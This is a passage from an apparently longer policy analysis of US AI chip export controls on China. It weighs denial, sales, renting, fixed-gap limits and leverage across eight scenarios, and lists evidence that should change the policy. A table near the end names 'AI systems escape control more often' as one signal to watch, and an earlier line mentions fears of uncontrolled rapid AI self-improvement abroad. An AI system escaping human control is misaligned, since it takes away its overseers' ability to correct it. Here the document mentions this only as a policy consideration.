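A single probability for early AGI leaves out much of what determines V and q. In their January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions instead. Will AI progress toward superintelligence, or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive but limited and uneven? Will breakthroughs be easy for rivals to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating on using AI and copying what others invent? Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

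| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Advice that bears on chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten export controls as far as the government can enforce them, across the whole chip supply chain |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | No specific advice on controls; protect model weights, compute and talent, and share access selectively |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Controls can buy time, but are nearly useless if China has a good alternative to American chips |
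| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | No specific advice on controls; use a brief lead to build defenses, and compete to spread American systems |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Controls still help to slow China, but should not hinder American AI exports elsewhere |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | No specific advice on controls; share safe systems with partners and keep critical parts at home |
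| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Controls help less, and in extreme cases could hurt the effort to spread American systems |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | No specific advice on controls; make American and allied systems the world's default |

The advice on controls depends at least as much on how easy it is to catch up as on whether superintelligence is possible. In World One, where superintelligence is possible and catching up is hard, the United States should restrict everything it can. Controls keep most of their value in World Five, where AI is bounded but catching up is still hard. Their value is in doubt in World Three, where superintelligence is possible but catching up is easy, because they buy some time at best. In World Seven, where AI is bounded and catching up is easy, controls may even be harmful.

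None of the three questions is about when AGI will arrive. For example, an AI that matched people at nearly all cognitive work in 2028 and then improved slowly would be early AGI, but it would belong in one of the bounded worlds. Someone who has only a date for AGI still has to answer all three questions to use this method.

The evidence from 2026 fits World Four fairly well. AI has begun to speed up AI research, Chinese companies match public American models within months, and Beijing mostly prioritizes using AI. Sullivan and Feldman recommend neither tighter nor looser chip controls in that world. But Chinese companies may have caught up easily partly because they could rent American chips and distill American models, and both became harder in 2026. If so, the United States may be moving toward World Two.

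Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that export controls can therefore change which world the country is in. This makes the method harder to use. Denial might move the United States from World Four to World Two by making it harder for China to catch up. If it also convinced Beijing to race, the result would be World One, where they think a struggle resembling an arms race is likely. They also expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first.

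They recommend that policymakers first check whether a policy makes sense in the world they think most likely, then look for ways to limit the damage in the most dangerous worlds, even if those are less likely. They also recommend favoring policies that work in several worlds or that the government can reverse. The method has no rule for how much likelier or more dangerous one world must be to outweigh another, so an official still needs something like the threshold formula to settle a close case.

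### Which mistakes Washington can undo

Washington can lift a ban almost at once, but it has no comparable way to take back a chip once a Chinese company owns it. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. *China Won't Get Addicted to America's Chips*, a 2025 letter to the editor in the WSJ, endorses Rush Doshi and Chris McGuire's argument that sales would "liquidate" American leverage by letting China stockpile chips that are now scarce there.

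This suggests denying the chips while the date is uncertain and selling them later if AGI turns out to be far away. But the customers may not come back. In August, after Washington had allowed H200 sales, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia still forecast no data center revenue from China. Nvidia made some sales that autumn, but AsiaOne reports that its November forecast again included none of these chips.

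ITIF suggests that a lost market might stay lost because China wants its own products to be good enough to replace imports, not necessarily the best in the world. Once a Chinese chip meets a company's needs, a faster American chip has to offer enough extra value to justify the political risk of buying it. Winter-Levy mentions that earlier American controls on commercial satellite exports may have helped foreign rivals grow and reduced the American share of the world market.

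Lost business outside China may be hard to recover too. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the November rule on rented chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If Washington repealed the rule in 2028, some of those customers would already have signed contracts with other suppliers.

The effects of losing the Chinese market could last much longer than the effects of selling China chips. The 890,000 H200s that the January 2026 terms allowed would have added nearly a third to China's compute. If China's total compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, those chips would equal only about 2% of it after three years. Selling them would be a serious mistake if AGI arrived during those three years, before growth had made them such a small share, and a minor one if it arrived in 2040. Losing the Chinese market would matter little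 if AGI arrived by 2029, but if it arrived later, the damage could last for decades.

Denial still has an advantage, because its losses build up slowly while the government learns more about the date of AGI. If Washington could recover 60% of C by lifting a ban after a few years, C would fall from 1 to 0.4, and with qV at 3 the threshold for denial would fall from 25% to 12%. Washington would probably lose even less by waiting on the H200, since Beijing is already keeping most of them out. This advantage disappears if denial has a serious chance of causing a war, because issuing licenses later couldn't reverse that.

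### What a mixed policy has to achieve

Washington can also choose a policy between full denial and open sales, but a compromise isn't automatically safer. If it gives up half the gain from denial and avoids half the harm, its expected value is halfway between those of the two extremes, so it can't beat the better one.

A mixed policy is better than full denial or open sales only if it keeps most of the gain from denial while avoiding much of the cost. Suppose early AGI is 25% likely, the gain from denial if AGI comes early (qV) is 3, and the cost if it doesn't (C) is 1. Full denial and open sales are then equally good. A policy that keeps 80% of the gain but only 40% of the cost is better than either by 0.25 × 2.4 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. One that keeps 40% of the gain and 60% of the cost is worse than either by 0.15.

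### Denying China while selling elsewhere

The best-known mixed policy is to deny chips to China and sell them to most other countries. Sullivan, who supports it, told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted the world, including the Persian Gulf, to run on American chips and AI, so long as buyers met high security standards. He also wanted to limit US chip sales to the Gulf, because he thought that most of American AI companies' new computing capacity should be in the United States.

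This policy can keep most of the benefit of denying China chips without losing other markets. It can't recover the Chinese market, and it works only if buyers don't resell or rent too many chips to China.

Early AGI could also make data centers in other countries dangerous, even if no chip reached China. In Winter-Levy's account, supporters of control fear that a host government could steal model weights from a data center on its territory, or seize the site if it thought a breakthrough was near. They cite precedents including Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956. Labenz worried that someone might set off rapid AI self-improvement at a five-gigawatt data center in Saudi Arabia, outside American control. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, such a site could run about 3.5 million H100s, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of what China's entire AI sector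 needed in May 2026.

Sullivan agreed that the most advanced training runs should take place in the United States. Someone who expects AGI soon therefore has a reason to limit both sales to China and very large data centers in third countries. That reason does not apply to ordinary sales to a Brazilian hospital or an Indonesian bank.

### Selling older chips with a fixed gap

Another option is to let China buy only chips well behind the best. The January 2026 terms did this by capping speed just above the H200's. According to Tech Policy Press, a House committee advanced a stricter version that month, the AI Overwatch Act. The bill would require the government to refuse licenses for chips more powerful than the H200 and for new chips close to that limit, so that Nvidia could not design another chip like the H20 to fit just under it. Congress would have 30 days to review any license and could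 block it.

A fixed speed limit leaves China with the same chip while American chips improve, whereas a rule that keeps China a fixed number of generations behind lets the limit rise as they do. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H200. If every generation brought a similar improvement, a two-generation gap would let China buy chips about a fifth as fast as the best. China could make up for that by buying five times as many. They would use more electricity, but China has plenty. A rule about the age of chips therefore limits China's compute only if it comes with a limit on their number.

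Fixed-gap sales have recovered little of the Chinese market so far because Beijing has kept most H200s out. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) criticized the H200 deal for getting little in return for chips that China didn't want. If Beijing let more in, the policy would earn more but also add more to China's compute. It is worth considering mainly for someone who thinks AGI is probably more than five years away and expects Beijing to keep allowing purchases.

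### Renting instead of selling

Renting chips to Chinese companies gives Washington more control than selling them, because the chips stay in a data center outside China. The operator can cut off a customer in a day, and its billing records show roughly how much compute the customer used. Chinese companies also keep using Nvidia's software, and Beijing doesn't have to approve any imports. Renting therefore addresses two of the main weaknesses of H200 sales.

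Renting also has a serious weakness, because a developer can copy a model's finished weights to China before losing access to the chips, and the model will keep working after the cutoff. Chinese companies have also been able to rent newer chips than they could legally buy. If a government allowed unlimited rentals until AGI looked close, China might already have trained the models it wanted. A sudden cutoff would still reduce the number of copies China could run and the number of experiments it could do next.

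How much to allow therefore depends on the purpose. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond to the November rule by training at home and running their models overseas. Licenses could encourage this by letting developers use rented chips to answer customers' questions in Brazil, for instance, but not to train models. Inspectors would have trouble telling some kinds of training from ordinary use, so the limit on each customer's total compute would still matter.

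Renting chips to Chinese companies under license is easier to reverse than other ways of doing business with them. It could suit an official who thinks AGI is probably far off but wants to be able to respond if she is wrong. The November rule makes this policy possible because it requires licenses but doesn't require officials to refuse them all. Renting would only be a safeguard if contracts were short, however. Many existing contracts in Southeast Asia run for five to seven years, and breaking them would make American suppliers look unreliable.

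### Trading access for concessions

Winter-Levy calls another approach the strategy of leverage. Washington would negotiate chip exports country by country and ask for something in return, rather than limit them to a small group of allies or leave them to the market. Some supporters want only AI safety and security commitments, such as reporting serious AI incidents, checking who uses large data centers and protecting model weights. Others would also ask for help on unrelated matters, such as military bases and votes at the United Nations.

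His main example is the Emirati company G42, which reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed Huawei's equipment before Washington approved its partnership with Microsoft. This suggests that leverage can work on a country with good reasons to stay close to the United States. But the negotiations were slow, and Emirati sources told him that China pointed to the delays as evidence of American arrogance. Washington can also misjudge what its chips are worth to a buyer, and ask for too little in return or for so much that the buyer may turn to China.

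Winter-Levy wrote about countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and the strategy is much harder to use on China itself. People disagree about whether sales there create leverage or destroy it. CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) argued that the United States was giving up long-term influence over Chinese AI by cutting China off, and speeding up China's drive to make its own chips. The WSJ letter argues nearly the reverse. Both claims are partly right. A threat to stop deliveries works only if the buyer needs the next one, so the United States has little leverage if it sells China no chips or has just sold it enough to stockpile.

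Beijing's expectation of a cutoff reduces the leverage further. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that China knows Washington could cut off its chips at any time, so it will subsidize its own industry whether or not sales continue. The Cipher Brief describes the licensed sales as an attempt to keep some leverage through controlled access, but it also reports critics' fear that American companies would be financing the Chinese AI meant to replace them. According to Chatham House, controls on chips alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI, which limits what Beijing would concede to have them lifted.

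Leverage also depends on timing, because it declines as China makes more of its own chips, and using it requires negotiations that may take years. If AGI is two years away, Washington would have to offer a simple trade quickly, such as a fixed amount of rented compute in return for inspections of large Chinese data centers. It could stop the rentals if the inspections stopped. An official who thinks a few months' lead would be decisive might reject even that trade, while one who mainly fears losing control of AI might readily accept it.

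### Evidence that should change the policy

An official can revise a policy more sensibly if she decides beforehand what evidence would change her mind. Sullivan and Feldman want the government to have a plan ready for each of their eight worlds. They also want intelligence agencies to track how fast frontier AI advances, how quickly others copy it and where China invests.

If Chinese models are still only a few months behind at the end of 2027, denial may have failed, or it may have stopped China from catching up completely. A better test is whether the lag grew as much as the loss of compute should have made it grow. By a rough estimate, halving China's compute adds about three months to the lag, so an increase from three months to six after such a loss would mean that denial was working as expected.

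That test requires knowing how much compute China lost, which smuggling makes hard to measure. On December 3, 2026, Huang told senators he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would power about a million H100s.

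Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, reports that Nvidia will require smaller cloud companies to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of people using its advanced chips. If the tool works and Nvidia shares the results, the government could use them to check its estimates of Chinese rentals.

| What to watch | Strengthens the case for denial | Weakens it or favors another policy |
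|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up AI research | The speed-up grows while AGI still seems a few years away | Progress stalls, or AGI seems so close that only limits on rentals could work in time |
| How far Chinese models lag | The lag grows as China loses compute | The lag stays the same despite a large loss of compute |
| Smuggled and rented chips | Both fall in 2027, and gray-market prices rise | Smuggling replaces most of the lost rentals |
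| Chinese chip production | Memory and advanced machines remain scarce | Huawei can meet most Chinese demand, so denying finished chips achieves little |
| Demand for Nvidia's chips | Other customers buy everything Nvidia can make | Nvidia has unsold chips, so lost Chinese sales reduce its research and investment |
| Beijing's import policy | Beijing keeps refusing American chips, so denial costs little | Beijing commits to years of imports, which favors sales if AGI is probably late |
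| Beijing's AI priorities | Frontier developers get first claim on chips and electricity | Beijing keeps putting adoption first |
| Chinese retaliation | Beijing protests but takes little action | Beijing cuts off rare earths or attacks American AI projects |
| Safety and verification | Developers control stronger models reliably | AI systems escape control more often, or Beijing accepts inspections, both of which favor an agreement |

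Two of these signs could favor either denying or selling chips. If Beijing began racing for AGI, denying it chips would be more valuable, but Beijing would also have more reason to retaliate. If AI research sped up faster, each month of lead would be worth more, but a new ban would have less time to extend the lead. In both cases the official should re-estimate q, V and X separately before she changes the policy.
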